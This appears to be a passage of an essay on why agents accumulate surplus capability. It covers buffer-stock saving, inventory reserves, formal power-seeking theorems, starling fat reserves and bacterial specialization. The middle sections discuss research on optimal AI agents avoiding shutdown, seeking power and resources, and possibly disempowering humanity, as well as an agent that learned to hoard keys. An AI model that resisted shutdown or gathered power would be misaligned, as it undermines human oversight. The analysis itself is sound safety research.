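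A value can stay the same on average and still almost always fall to zero. Suppose a unit's value starts at 1 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 20 percent each period. After 100 periods with as many rises as falls, the value is 0.13, and after 1,000 it is about a billionth. The average stays at 1 because a unit is worth an enormous amount to a few extremely unlucky savers. In the real model, income shocks matter less as the saver gets richer, so the value falls more slowly.

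"Random enough" means that, however much the saver has learned, there is always at least some fixed chance that the discounted value of its future income lies outside any sufficiently narrow range. Ordinary noise meets this condition, so a saver who understands its environment perfectly still accumulates. Ignorance that learning eventually removes does not meet it, because no such chance remains once the saver knows all its future income. The result therefore supports the persistence argument's conclusion without relying on its claim that the environment stays unfamiliar.

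Chamberlain and Wilson admitted that their proof gives no very convincing economic explanation. Risk aversion doesn't explain the result, as they showed with the example of a saver who has a finite horizon and whose marginal utility falls in a straight line over a large range of consumption. If this saver's income is equally likely to drift up or down, it may spend exactly what it earns in every period, however large the risk. Over an infinite future, however, marginal utility can't keep falling in a straight line, because it would eventually drop below zero. It has to flatten out at some level of consumption. That flattening is prudence, so prudence probably explains at least part of the result.

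The theorem also doesn't specify how fast wealth grows, and it depends on the return the saver can get. If returns vary, the version for steady long-run conditions requires the average logarithm of βR to be above zero, which is harder to satisfy than an average return above the discount rate. Suppose savings are equally likely to gain 30 percent or lose 20 percent each year. The average return is 5 percent, but a good year followed by a bad one leaves the saver with only 4 percent more. With β = 0.97, the average logarithm is negative, so this version no longer guarantees unlimited growth.

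### Why impatient savers stop

Most economic models assume that savers are less patient than this. Such savers would borrow or run down their wealth if they knew their income in advance. Carroll (1992) describes how, when income is uncertain, their impatience and prudence balance at a target level of wealth. They save when their wealth is below the target, because prudence outweighs impatience, and spend when it is above.

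A small example shows how the target depends on patience. A household earns 1 a year, receives no interest, and has a relative risk aversion of 2. Each year there is a chance p that its income stops for good. At the target, it spends what it earns and keeps its savings constant. The target, in years of income, is

√(p / (p + 1/β − 1)) / (1 − √β).

The numerator is what the household would spend in the first year after losing its income, compared with 1 a year before the loss. The denominator reflects how long the savings have to last, since the household cuts its spending each year to √β times the previous year's. The table shows how the target changes if the household learns that the risk is 1 percent a year rather than the 2 percent it had feared.

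| Discount factor | Target at a 2% risk | Target at a 1% risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 26% |
| 0.95 | 20.7 | 15.8 | 24% |
| 0.99 | 163 | 141 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 1,951 | 1,906 | 2% |

As β approaches 1, the target grows without limit and learning affects it less. A very patient household wants to live almost as well after the loss as before, so its target depends mainly on how long the savings must last and little on how likely the loss is. An impatient household accepts a much larger drop in spending after an unlikely loss, so its target falls more when it learns that the risk is lower.

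These targets are so large because the household loses all its income permanently. If the income returned after a year, savings of about one year's income would cover one such loss, however patient the household was.

Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, work out how impatient a saver must be for a target to exist. When income grows, the target is a ratio of wealth to income, and the saver must be impatient enough relative to that growth. Suppose income grows by 2 percent a year, interest is 3 percent, β is 0.98 and relative risk aversion is 2. Then βR is slightly above 1, but without risk the saver would want consumption to grow by only about 0.5 percent a year, which is less than income growth. If lasting shocks to income are small enough, this saver has a finite target for the ratio, and its wealth grows without limit but only in step with its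 income.

Impatience doesn't guarantee a limit on the size of a reserve. Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example by Schechtman and Escudero in which consumption grows without limit even though βR is below 1. Schechtman and Escudero also gave a condition on the utility function that rules this out.

People may save towards a target for only part of their lives. An earlier version of the same paper (Carroll, 2011) cites estimates by Gourinchas and Parker that the average household does so from age 25 until about 40 to 45. Using different data, Cagetti found that the median household does so into its fifties.

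### When everyone saves at once

Very patient savers may lower the interest rate through their own saving. If every household in an economy had βR = 1 and a noisy income, all of them would try to accumulate without limit. Their savings would pay for more machines and buildings, and each additional machine would earn less than the last. If output rises with the cube root of capital, as is commonly assumed, doubling the capital lowers the return on an extra unit by 37 percent, for example from 6 percent a year to 3.8 percent. A household with a discount rate of 5 percent would accumulate without limit at 6 percent but not at 3.8 percent.

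In the long run, the interest rate therefore settles below the discount rate, and households hold finite wealth. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, modelled an economy of many households that cannot insure their earnings. With plausible risks, precaution raises the economy's saving rate by less than 3 percentage points. The 1994 journal version adds that the increase could be as much as 7 to 14 points if earnings vary enough and the changes last long enough.

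Miao (2002), in *Stationary Equilibria of Economies with a Continuum of Heterogeneous Consumers*, showed that when households differ in patience, the interest rate is below even the most patient households' discount rate, as long as the borrowing limit meets a certain condition.

A single household is too small to lower the interest rate by saving, so this limit comes from many households saving at once. An agent that controlled a large share of an economy's resources would lower its own returns by saving, unless it could keep finding new uses for capital that paid as well as the old ones.

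### Covering only the lead time

The robot's reserve had to last for its whole horizon only because it could not get more sealant. This is the most serious weakness in the persistence argument. If the robot can order sealant whenever it runs low, its reserve only has to last until the next delivery, however long it expects to stay in the building. The usual formula for this safety stock is

safety stock = z × s × √L,

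where L is the lead time in weeks and z is the number of standard deviations to hold. As before, a robot that has only estimated the average should multiply the result by √(1 + L/n). With 100 weeks of records, a lead time of four weeks and z = 2, it needs 41 units. To last ten years without deliveries, it would need a reserve of 1,136 units on top of its expected use. The figure of 41 stays the same whether the robot plans to work for ten years or a hundred.

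Research on inventories supports this even when the horizon is infinite. *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem* gives conditions under which a planner with such a horizon should follow a base-stock policy, which means ordering enough in each period to bring stock, including what is already on its way, up to a set level. The model allows demand to change over time, but when deliveries take time, it assumes that unmet demand is carried over until more stock arrives, so the planner can always make up a shortage later.

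A reserve for a long lead time must be much larger when average demand drifts. *A Single-Item Inventory Model for a Non-Stationary Demand Process* (Graves, 1997) models demand whose average follows a random path. When the average is steady, quadrupling the lead time only doubles the safety stock, but when it drifts, each extra week of lead time eventually adds more stock than the week before. By Graves's formula, the robot in the drifting building needs 48 units for a four-week lead time and 563 for a year. In a steady building where it knows the average, it needs 40 and 144.

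The robot also has to estimate its needs over the lead time correctly. Prak and colleagues simulated a planner who aimed to avoid shortages in 95 percent of deliveries, with a lead time of four periods. When the planner used average demand over the last eight periods and ignored the error in that average, only 89 percent of deliveries avoided shortages, so shortages were more than twice as common as intended.

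If the robot keeps a smaller reserve, its supplier may need a larger one. With a four-week lead time, when use in the drifting building is one unit higher than expected, the robot orders about 1.4 units, one to replace what it used and the rest to cover higher use in the weeks ahead. The supplier therefore faces more variable demand than the robot does. If the supplier serves a hundred robots whose needs are independent, it needs only about ten times the reserve it would need for one, because high and low orders partly cancel out. This saving disappears if all the robots need sealant at the same time, which is also when deliveries are most likely to fail.

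### When the agent may not be able to buy later

The horizon matters again if a capability may become unavailable, for example because a rival takes the last supply. Suppose the robot might need a rare pump part that costs almost nothing to buy and 10 a year to store. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that it needs the part, once at most, and it would lose 1,000 if it then had no part. As long as the maker is in business, the robot can get the part immediately, so it has no reason to store one.

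Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the maker closes for good. After it closes, having the part is worth about 90 to a robot with a ten-year horizon and about 320 to one with a fifty-year horizon, after storage costs. Waiting another year to buy the part saves each robot 10 but carries a 5 percent chance of losing that value. The expected loss is about 5 for the first robot, so it should wait, and about 16 for the second, so it should buy now. Even though both robots know every probability exactly, the one with the longer horizon holds surplus capability because it is more likely to need the part eventually and may not get another chance to buy it.

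If the robot learns that the maker has only a 1 percent chance of closing each year, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 3, even with the fifty-year horizon, and the robot should wait to get the part. Similarly, an agent without competitors has less reason to acquire resources early than one whose rivals may take them first.

Households can borrow when they need money, which is like buying a part when it is needed. *Leverage constraints and real interest rates* analyses households that can borrow only up to a limit. Since a household at the limit has no protection against a further loss of income, households save more as they approach it. In the model, this motive can be strong enough to push interest rates well below the discount rate of even the most patient households.

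Later deliveries also don't help if a shortage destroys the agent. Suppose the robot receives sealant every week but would stop working permanently if it ever ran out. In a steady building where the robot knows the average, the following reserves keep its chance of ever running out at 2.3 percent, which is the chance of running out in a single week with a reserve of two standard deviations.

| Horizon | Reserve at the start of each week |
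|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 |
| 1 year | 33 |
| 10 years | 39 |
| 100 years | 44 |

The longer the robot wants to survive, the smaller the risk it can accept each week. But when use follows a normal distribution, its reserve grows slowly because extreme weeks are very rare. Extending the horizon from one year to a hundred increases the reserve by only a third. If extreme weeks were more common, so that doubling the size of a surge made it only eight times rarer, the same extension would make the reserve four to five times as large.

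## Reasons to accumulate that do not depend on uncertainty

Every reserve discussed so far has protected an agent against something it could not predict, or kept a choice open until it knew more. A repair robot that had finished learning would have neither motive, because it would know every machine in its building and exactly what it was trying to achieve. It may still want more tools, more energy or a longer working life because it can use them. The best-known formal results on power-seeking concern agents of this kind.

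### A small graph of rooms

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, receives a reward that depends on the state it is in, and discounts later rewards by β. The agent always follows the policy with the highest total discounted reward. The power of a state s is

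power(s) = ((1 − β)/β) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the part of that total it gets for already being in s. E is the average over many possible reward functions, each representing a goal. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per period, so a state from which the agent could collect a reward of 1 in every later period has a power of 1.

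In the paper's main example, an agent chooses between a left room, a right room and a shutdown state, and can never leave the one it picks. Each room has an entrance, an upper spot and a lower spot. In the right room, the agent can stay in either spot indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower spot, but must return there after each visit to the upper one.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state offers only one reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. The right room offers the better of two, which is 2/3 on average. The power of the left room, measured from the lower spot, is (2/3 + β/2)/(1 + β), because the agent can occupy a better upper spot only every other period. This is 0.67 when β is close to 0 and 0.58 when β is close to 1.

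The table shows the share of random goals for which each first move is best. These shares are averages over goals, but any actual agent has one particular goal.

| First move | Agent that counts only the next reward (β = 0) | Very patient agent (β close to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | 33% | 47% |
| Left room | 33% | 29% |
| Shutdown | 33% | 24% |

The impatient agent compares only the two entrances and the shutdown state, which are equally likely to have the highest reward. The patient agent cares mainly about where it will end up, and the room on the right has the most good places to stay.

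Turner and colleagues' proof does not require random rewards. One goal that favours the left room gives a reward of 10 in that room's upper spot and 6 everywhere else. A patient agent then averages 8 per period on the left and 6 on the right. If the two rooms swap rewards, it averages 6 on the left and 10 on the right. Every goal that favours the left room has a partner like this that favours the right, but some goals favour the right room both before and after a swap. One example gives 11 in the upper left spot, 10 in the upper right and 0 elsewhere, so the agent averages 5.5 on the left and 10 on the right. At least as many goals therefore favour the right room as the left.

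Turner and colleagues prove this for every discount factor when one part of an environment contains a copy of another. For agents that maximize average reward, they need weaker conditions, and they show that avoiding any single inescapable state is best for most goals. Models often represent shutdown as such a state, so avoiding shutdown is best for most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the usual score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with β close to 1 tend to accumulate resources.

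The option with more power is not always better for most goals. In another of their examples, one path leads to three final states and has a power of 3/4. A second path leads to only two of those states and has a power of 2/3. The first path takes longer to reach the two shared states, so it is best only for the one-third of goals that favour the remaining state.

### Whose uncertainty the theorem describes

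The agent in these results already knows every state, every move and its own goal. The average over goals represents the uncertainty of an observer who has to predict what the agent will do without knowing its goal. Because the agent has no uncertainty for experience to reduce, the theorem predicts no decline in power-seeking as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.

For the same reason, we can infer little about surplus from the theorem. A patient agent that goes to the right room because it prefers the upper spot will go to that spot and stay. It never uses the lower spot and would lose nothing if someone closed it. The agent values only one of its options, though an observer may describe it as keeping them open.

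*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) analyses a different case, a game in which a human tells an AI system its objective only after it has started to act. Until then, the system does best by planning for a range of plausible objectives. If a patient agent in the graph had to choose a room before learning its rewards, it would always go right, because each room's power would then equal the reward per period it could expect there. If it learned its rewards first, it would go right only 47 percent of the time, and its average reward would rise from 0.67 to 0.81. The drop from 100 to 47 percent is due to option value, which disappears once the agent knows its rewards. Even then, the right room is the most common choice.

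Learning about the environment can also increase an agent's power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a world in which going left leads to two outcomes and going right leads to three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that knows nothing acts at random and gets 1/2 on average. Once it has found everything except those two actions, it can choose the best of three outcomes and averages 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose the best of five and averages 5/6. Finding the two rare actions also changes which direction keeps more options open, because the right goes from one usable outcome to three while the left still has two. Similarly, a robot that learns to use an oscilloscope gains a reason to carry one.

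### What counts as more power

Turner and colleagues assume that agents maximize a sum of rewards over time. Tarsney drops this assumption and compares positions by the prospects they offer, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He then asks what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no goal is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

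| Position A gives more power than position B if it offers | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| Everything B offers, and more | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| Everything B offers, and more in every direction | Is practically certain to choose A |
| The same as B with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| The same as B with the outcomes relabelled, and more in every direction | Is more likely to choose A than B |

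An all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power can provide more in every direction, because it raises the chance of success whatever the agent wants. Tarsney admits that this is considerably idealized. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the two definitions without relabelling seldom apply exactly. But they do imply that any agent that cares about outcomes will accept a small enough risk of disaster to reach a position that offers more in every direction.

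Many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25 percent. An easy-to-please agent, which dislikes only one outcome, prefers the first position because it can guarantee a good outcome. A hard-to-please agent, which likes only one outcome, prefers the second because its chance of success is 25 percent instead of 11. Neither position gives more power in a sense that predicts which one an agent with unknown goals will choose.

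Information is also a convergent goal in Tarsney's framework. Free information never leaves an agent with fewer prospects, because the agent can ignore it and still do everything it could have done before. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. But information has no value to an agent that already knows the answer. A robot that knows who made the building's pumps gains nothing by opening another casing to check. An agent with perfect knowledge would therefore stop seeking information but would still seek energy.

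### Resources as inputs

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In each period, their agent divides its resources among the separate regions of its universe. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may consume resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Technology also counts as a resource, since a machine makes further actions possible. The agent knows all the rules and chooses the plan that leads to the best final state.

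In this model, extra resources never hurt the agent, because they can only add to what it is able to do, but they help only if its best plan includes an action that needs them. Even in a region the agent does not care about, it may find a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns whatever it uses and yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. They prove that adding a cheap lunch to a plan that gathered nothing from that region never makes the plan worse, as long as the cheap lunch uses only resources the plan left idle.

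If the agent has no use for new resources, a plan that gathers them is no worse than one that leaves them, but also no better, so the agent is indifferent between the two. In the model, idle resources remain available without upkeep, and delay does not matter because only the final state counts. If resources needed even a little upkeep, or if the agent slightly preferred to finish early, it would prefer not to gather resources it would never use. The argument for accumulation is therefore strongest when the agent can always use more resources to further its goal.

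### How know-how changes the demand for resources

With a goal of that kind, learning can increase how much an agent wants. Suppose the robot refurbishes pumps. With K units of equipment it produces output worth A√K a week, where A measures its know-how, and each unit of equipment costs c a week. It should add equipment until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs:

A/(2√K) = c, so K = (A/2c)².

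With A = 20 and c = 1, the robot should use 100 units of equipment, which produce output worth 200 and leave 100 after costs. If experience raises A by 10 percent, to 22, the best K rises by 21 percent, to 121, because better know-how makes every unit of equipment more productive. If experience instead cuts the cost of equipment by 10 percent, the best K rises by 23 percent. The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. If output were A × K^0.9, for example, the same 10 percent gain in know-how would raise the best K by 159 percent.

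A goal that the robot can fully meet has the opposite effect. Suppose the owner wants output worth 200 a week and has no use for more. The robot then needs (200/A)² units, which falls from 100 to 83 when A rises from 20 to 22. If it doesn't know A and would lose a great deal by falling short, it has to prepare for the lowest possible value of A. The table compares the two goals when A is equally likely to be 16 or 24 and the robot is indifferent to risk.

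| What the robot knows | Equipment for as much profit as possible | Equipment for output of exactly 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A is 16 or 24 | 100 | 156 |
| A is 16 | 64 | 156 |
| A is 24 | 144 | 69 |

With the limited goal, learning never makes the robot want more equipment, and good news lets it give up more than half of what it has. With the open-ended goal, the robot has no reserve to give up, because it chose the best amount for average know-how. After learning, it holds more equipment in one case and less in the other, and the average rises slightly, from 100 to 104.

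In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow studies how far random goals favour the means on Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental values. In a draft of the paper, he describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery. Bostrom's paperclip maker would likewise have no further use for resources if it were certain that it had made its 32 paperclips.

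### How strong the tendency is

Gallow's main criticism is that Bostrom is too quick to predict that agents will pursue a means just because it is useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

To test how much of the thesis holds, Gallow gives an agent random desires. How much it likes each possible course of the world is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, he finds that it tends to choose options that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources, improve technology or survive.

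The tendency to leave less to chance comes from averaging. Suppose two options each lead to one certain outcome and a third leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The third option's value is the average of four outcomes' values, so it is seldom very high or very low. If desires are normally distributed, the third option is best 28 percent of the time and each of the others 36 percent. Gallow adds that the results of better technology or cognition may be hard to foresee, which would make an agent slightly less likely to pursue either.

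The tendency towards more choices can be much larger. If an agent with random desires can take one of ten prizes, offered one a day, it takes the first only about a tenth of the time. But Gallow argues that this does not amount to self-preservation. He imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

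A reader of Gallow's draft objected that the model left out actions that put an agent in a better position for later. The reader proposed a million-period world in which an agent can make small changes directly or first improve its technology and make larger ones. Gallow answered that two tendencies would work against each other. There might be more plans that begin with better technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he did not know which tendency would be stronger. The reader then suggested removing both tendencies by making the world predictable and keeping the number of actions the same.

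The reader's objection seems right about long tasks. Suppose each ordinary change moves some quantity by 0.01, each change after a technological improvement moves it by 0.1, and the improvement takes one period. An agent that wants to move the quantity as far as possible in ten periods can move it by 0.1 without the improvement and by 0.9 with it. An agent with random desires may still be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, even if most of the plans that turn out best begin with the improvement. Gallow's assumption that desires are independent also makes such plans look less useful than they probably are. An agent that wants a quantity to be 100 would probably also like it to be 99, so it gains from being able to move the quantity toward 100.

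### From a useful means to a catastrophic one

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophic risk needs the last claim, but much of the reasoning behind it supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

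Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad also questions what Turner and colleagues' theorem can predict. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would favour Dreamland. If it had ten states in which the agent could stay, the share of random goals that send a very patient agent there would rise from 24 to 76 percent. One could object that a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, but then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

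Thorstad's other objection is that real agents do not get their values at random. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

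Defenders of the theorem can accept part of this. Turner and colleagues stress that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and note that designers usually try to specify good goals. In his thesis, Turner extends the results to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making and finds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

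Thorstad's objections are strongest against predictions based on counting goals. They are weaker against the pump example, which relies on one specific open-ended goal and on the cost of equipment. That example depends on whether the agent treats harm to others as a reason against acquiring equipment. Thorstad suggests that advanced systems would, citing a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real opportunities.

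### Capability in use and surplus

The refurbishing robot's best plan uses all 121 units of its equipment, so it has no surplus. The increase from 100 units therefore supports neither the familiarity argument nor the persistence argument.

Capability can also be idle without being surplus. If the robot knows that it will need 50 valves in March and can buy only ten a month, it should start buying them in November. Its stock then grows every month, even though the robot is certain how many valves it needs and what they are for. Similarly, a patient saver with βR above 1 accumulates wealth even when its income is certain, because it plans to spend more later.

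Adding the two kinds of capability together can hide how learning affects each. Suppose the refurbishing robot starts with 100 units in use and 30 in reserve. After a year, its know-how has risen by 10 percent, and it has 121 units in use and 20 in reserve. Its total has risen from 130 to 141 even though its reserve has shrunk. To tell the two kinds apart, its owner could guarantee immediate replacement units whenever the robot needs them. The robot would then have no reason to keep the 20 units in reserve, but it would still want the other 121.

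An agent may also come to value a resource for its own sake. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to treat collecting keys as a goal. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Knowing exactly how many chests there were would have given it no reason to stop, because it valued even the keys that were surplus to its designers' purpose. Thorstad notes that many examples like this involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the catastrophic case.

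The distinction between use and surplus provides only limited reassurance about safety. An agent with an open-ended goal could take control of a great many resources and use them all. It would then have no surplus, and better knowledge of its environment could lead it to take more.

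## Evidence from bacteria, birds, households and firms

An ideal test of the familiarity argument would compare agents that face the same dangers but know different amounts about them, and track their reserves as they learn. Biologists can come close to this with captive birds. They can also keep bacteria in one environment for decades, although the population adapts through natural selection, not through learning by individual cells. Economists mostly have to observe households and firms without controlling their circumstances.

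| Agent | How it adapts | Surplus | General or specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | Learning, plus inherited responses to irregular food | Body fat | General, since fat fuels any activity |
| Line of bacteria | Natural selection over generations | Ability to live on foods it never meets | Specific |
| Single bacterium | Inherited regulation | Idle protein-making machinery | General, since it can make any protein |
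| Household | Learning | Savings | General |
| Firm | Learning by managers, and the failure of some firms | Cash | General |

### Starlings that could see hunger coming

Fat helps a bird survive hours without food, but carrying it has disadvantages. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, list higher energy needs, poorer movement and a greater risk of injury. They defend the insurance hypothesis, which holds that humans and other vertebrates have evolved to store more fat when food is unpredictable.

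Starlings get heavier when experimenters take their food away at random times. But most such experiments compared birds on irregular food with birds that always had food, so irregularity and uncertainty changed together. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*, separated the two. They kept sixteen adult starlings in individual cages for 32 days. On 16 days, they removed each bird's food for five hours, starting at a random hour between 13:00 and 20:00. For eight birds, the inside of the food bowl was green for the hour before every deprivation and at no other time. The other eight saw a green bowl just as often, but half the time no deprivation followed.

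The cued birds ate less during the hour when the bowl was green, although Parker and colleagues had expected them to fill up. This response grew stronger over the 32 days, so the birds had evidently learned what the colour meant. On days of deprivation they lost less weight than the uncued birds, despite having eaten less, and they regained less the next day. The warning probably led them to burn less energy, but nobody measured this. They spent less of the warning hour sitting still, so they didn't save energy by resting then.

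Over the whole experiment, the uncued birds were heavier, after allowing for sex and how recently each bird had gone hungry. This fits the idea that predictability reduces the need for a reserve. An uncued bird could learn that food disappears for five hours on half of all days, but it could never learn which days. The green bowl removed that uncertainty an hour ahead. If a bird can cut its energy use within an hour, that warning is long enough for it to manage with less fat.

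The experiment gives much less support to the claim that a reserve shrinks as an agent learns. Both groups gained weight, by 1.43 grams (1.9 percent) on average, and Parker and colleagues detected no difference in the rate of gain (p = 0.52). They point out that the cued birds also faced unpredictable hunger until they had learned the cue. That would explain an early gain, but the cued birds should then have lost some of it after learning the cue. Parker and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's weights, so their analysis could not have shown a gain followed by a loss.

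These results are also hard to reconcile. Two groups that start at the same weight and gain at the same rate should stay equal, yet the uncued birds were heavier overall. They may already have been slightly heavier on day 1, by too little to detect with eight birds in a group. Or the groups may have diverged without this being detected, since the birds were weighed only every three or four days, often soon after a deprivation. Parker and colleagues also report that birds with a stronger response to the cue had steadier weights, but that comparison pools both groups, so it partly reflects the difference between them.

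The experiment had no group that always had food, so it's unclear how much of the shared gain came from the deprivations. The move to single cages might also have contributed. Bateson and Pepper describe a 19-week experiment that did have such a group. The birds with unpredictable food ended up about 2.7 percent heavier than that group and regrew their feathers more slowly, which suggests they built the reserve partly by using less energy to maintain their bodies.

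Some of the response may not depend on uncertainty. In experiments that Bateson and Pepper review, volunteers ate either six meals a day or a number that varied between three and nine a day, with the same total energy over two weeks. They knew their schedule in advance, yet on the irregular one their bodies burned less energy processing food. They did not gain significant weight in that time, though they would have if the effect had lasted. If starlings react to irregular meals in the same way, a cued bird will keep some extra fat however well it has learned the cue.

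A reliable cue also doesn't help an agent that fails to notice it. In 2018 van Berkel and colleagues dimmed the lights for half an hour before each deprivation and found no evidence that their starlings learned the connection. Parker and colleagues moved the cue into the bowl, made it last longer and varied the time of day, but they can't say which change explains their different result.

*Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* (Bateson, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) reports four small experiments in which starlings gained weight during one or two weeks of unpredictable food, even though they ate less. Two of the experiments then restored secure food, and the birds kept maintaining more body mass per gram of food for another one to two weeks. They had started to gain weight within a week of the food becoming unpredictable, so they began preparing for scarcity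 faster than they stopped. That could be sensible if starvation is much worse than carrying a few surplus grams, since a week of steady food is weak evidence that shortages are over.

The insurance hypothesis does not hold equally for every bird or every shortage. Zebra finches do not gain weight when food is unpredictable. Starlings that unpredictably lost 29 percent of their feeding time gained weight, but those that lost 40 percent got lighter, presumably because they could not find enough surplus food to store. People with insecure access to food have 21 percent higher odds of being overweight or obese. However, poverty could cause both, and no experiment has yet tested this by imposing full food insecurity on people.

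### Bacteria with one food

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose was the only food they could use. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh medium. They freeze samples at intervals to compare the bacteria with their ancestors. The populations had reached 75,000 generations by the time Lenski published *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*.

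The ancestors could live on dozens of other foods. Their descendants might lose this ability for two main reasons. One is a trade-off, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy, where the same mutations that help a cell grow on glucose make it worse at using something else. The other is neglect, or mutation accumulation. A mutation that ruins an unused ability does no harm in a flask of glucose, so natural selection doesn't remove it. The familiarity argument assumes a trade-off, because in it agents give up breadth when breadth doesn't benefit them.

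The explanations lead to different predictions. If trade-offs are the cause, most of the damage should occur early, when the bacteria are adapting fastest, and should affect the same abilities in every population. If neglect is the cause, damage should build up steadily and affect different abilities in different populations. It should also build up faster in populations with more mutations, and three of the twelve had developed faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold.

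*Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000), a dissertation from Lenski's laboratory, tested these predictions with plates that hold 95 foods and a dye that responds when cells respire. The test was informative for 64 of the foods. The populations as a group had declined on nine of these after 2,000 generations, on 16 after 10,000, and still on 16 after 20,000. The three populations with high mutation rates had not lost significantly more than the others. The same year, Cooper and Lenski published the conclusion that trade-offs mattered more than neglect.

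Fourteen years later, *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) identified a fault in the dye measurement. The dye results indicated that the evolved bacteria had become worse at using glucose, even though they grew on it much faster than their ancestors did. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly and added samples from generation 50,000. The numbers in the table are counts of strain-food pairs.

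| Generation and mutation rate | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew more slowly, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, ordinary rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000, high rate | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000, ordinary rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000, high rate | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations in glucose, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined. By generation 50,000 declines outnumbered gains, but only because of the seven strains with high mutation rates, five of which had become worse on nearly every food tested. In 61 cases one of these seven strains no longer grew on a food at the usual 37°C, but in 35 of those cases it grew at 30°C. This suggests that the strains lost these abilities through neglect, since random mutations tend to make proteins less stable and cooler conditions help unstable proteins hold together.

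The slow pace of neglect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a population has N cells, and each cell has on average μ new mutations per generation that make no difference in glucose. Nμ such mutations then arise each generation, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually spreading to every cell, so the population gains an average of μ lasting mutations per generation, whatever its size. The ancestor's genome-wide mutation rate was about 0.001 per generation, so a population gains at most 20 of these mutations in 20,000 generations and 50 in 50,000. At a hundred times that rate, it could gain 50 in 500 generations.

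Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, used the same reasoning to reassess the earlier study. Cooper still attributed losses that appeared early and in many populations at once to trade-offs, because neglect was too slow to explain them. But there were fewer trade-offs than the dye results had suggested, and neglect explained the later specialization of the strains with high mutation rates. Leiby and Marx caution that different populations may have acquired different helpful mutations with different side effects, so trade-offs may differ between them. To be sure what caused any one loss, researchers would have to put the mutation into an otherwise unchanged cell.

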